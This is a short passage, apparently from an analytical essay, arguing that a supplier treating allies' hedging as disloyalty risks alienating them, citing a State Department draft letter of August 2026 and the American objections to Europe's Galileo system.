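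The distinction matters in practice because a supplier that mistakes its customers' insurance for disloyalty may drive them further away. The State Department ran that risk when it objected to "duplicative initiatives" in its draft letter of August 2026. American officials made much the same complaint about Galileo, and Lewis describes four years of difficult negotiations before they accepted that Europe would build it.
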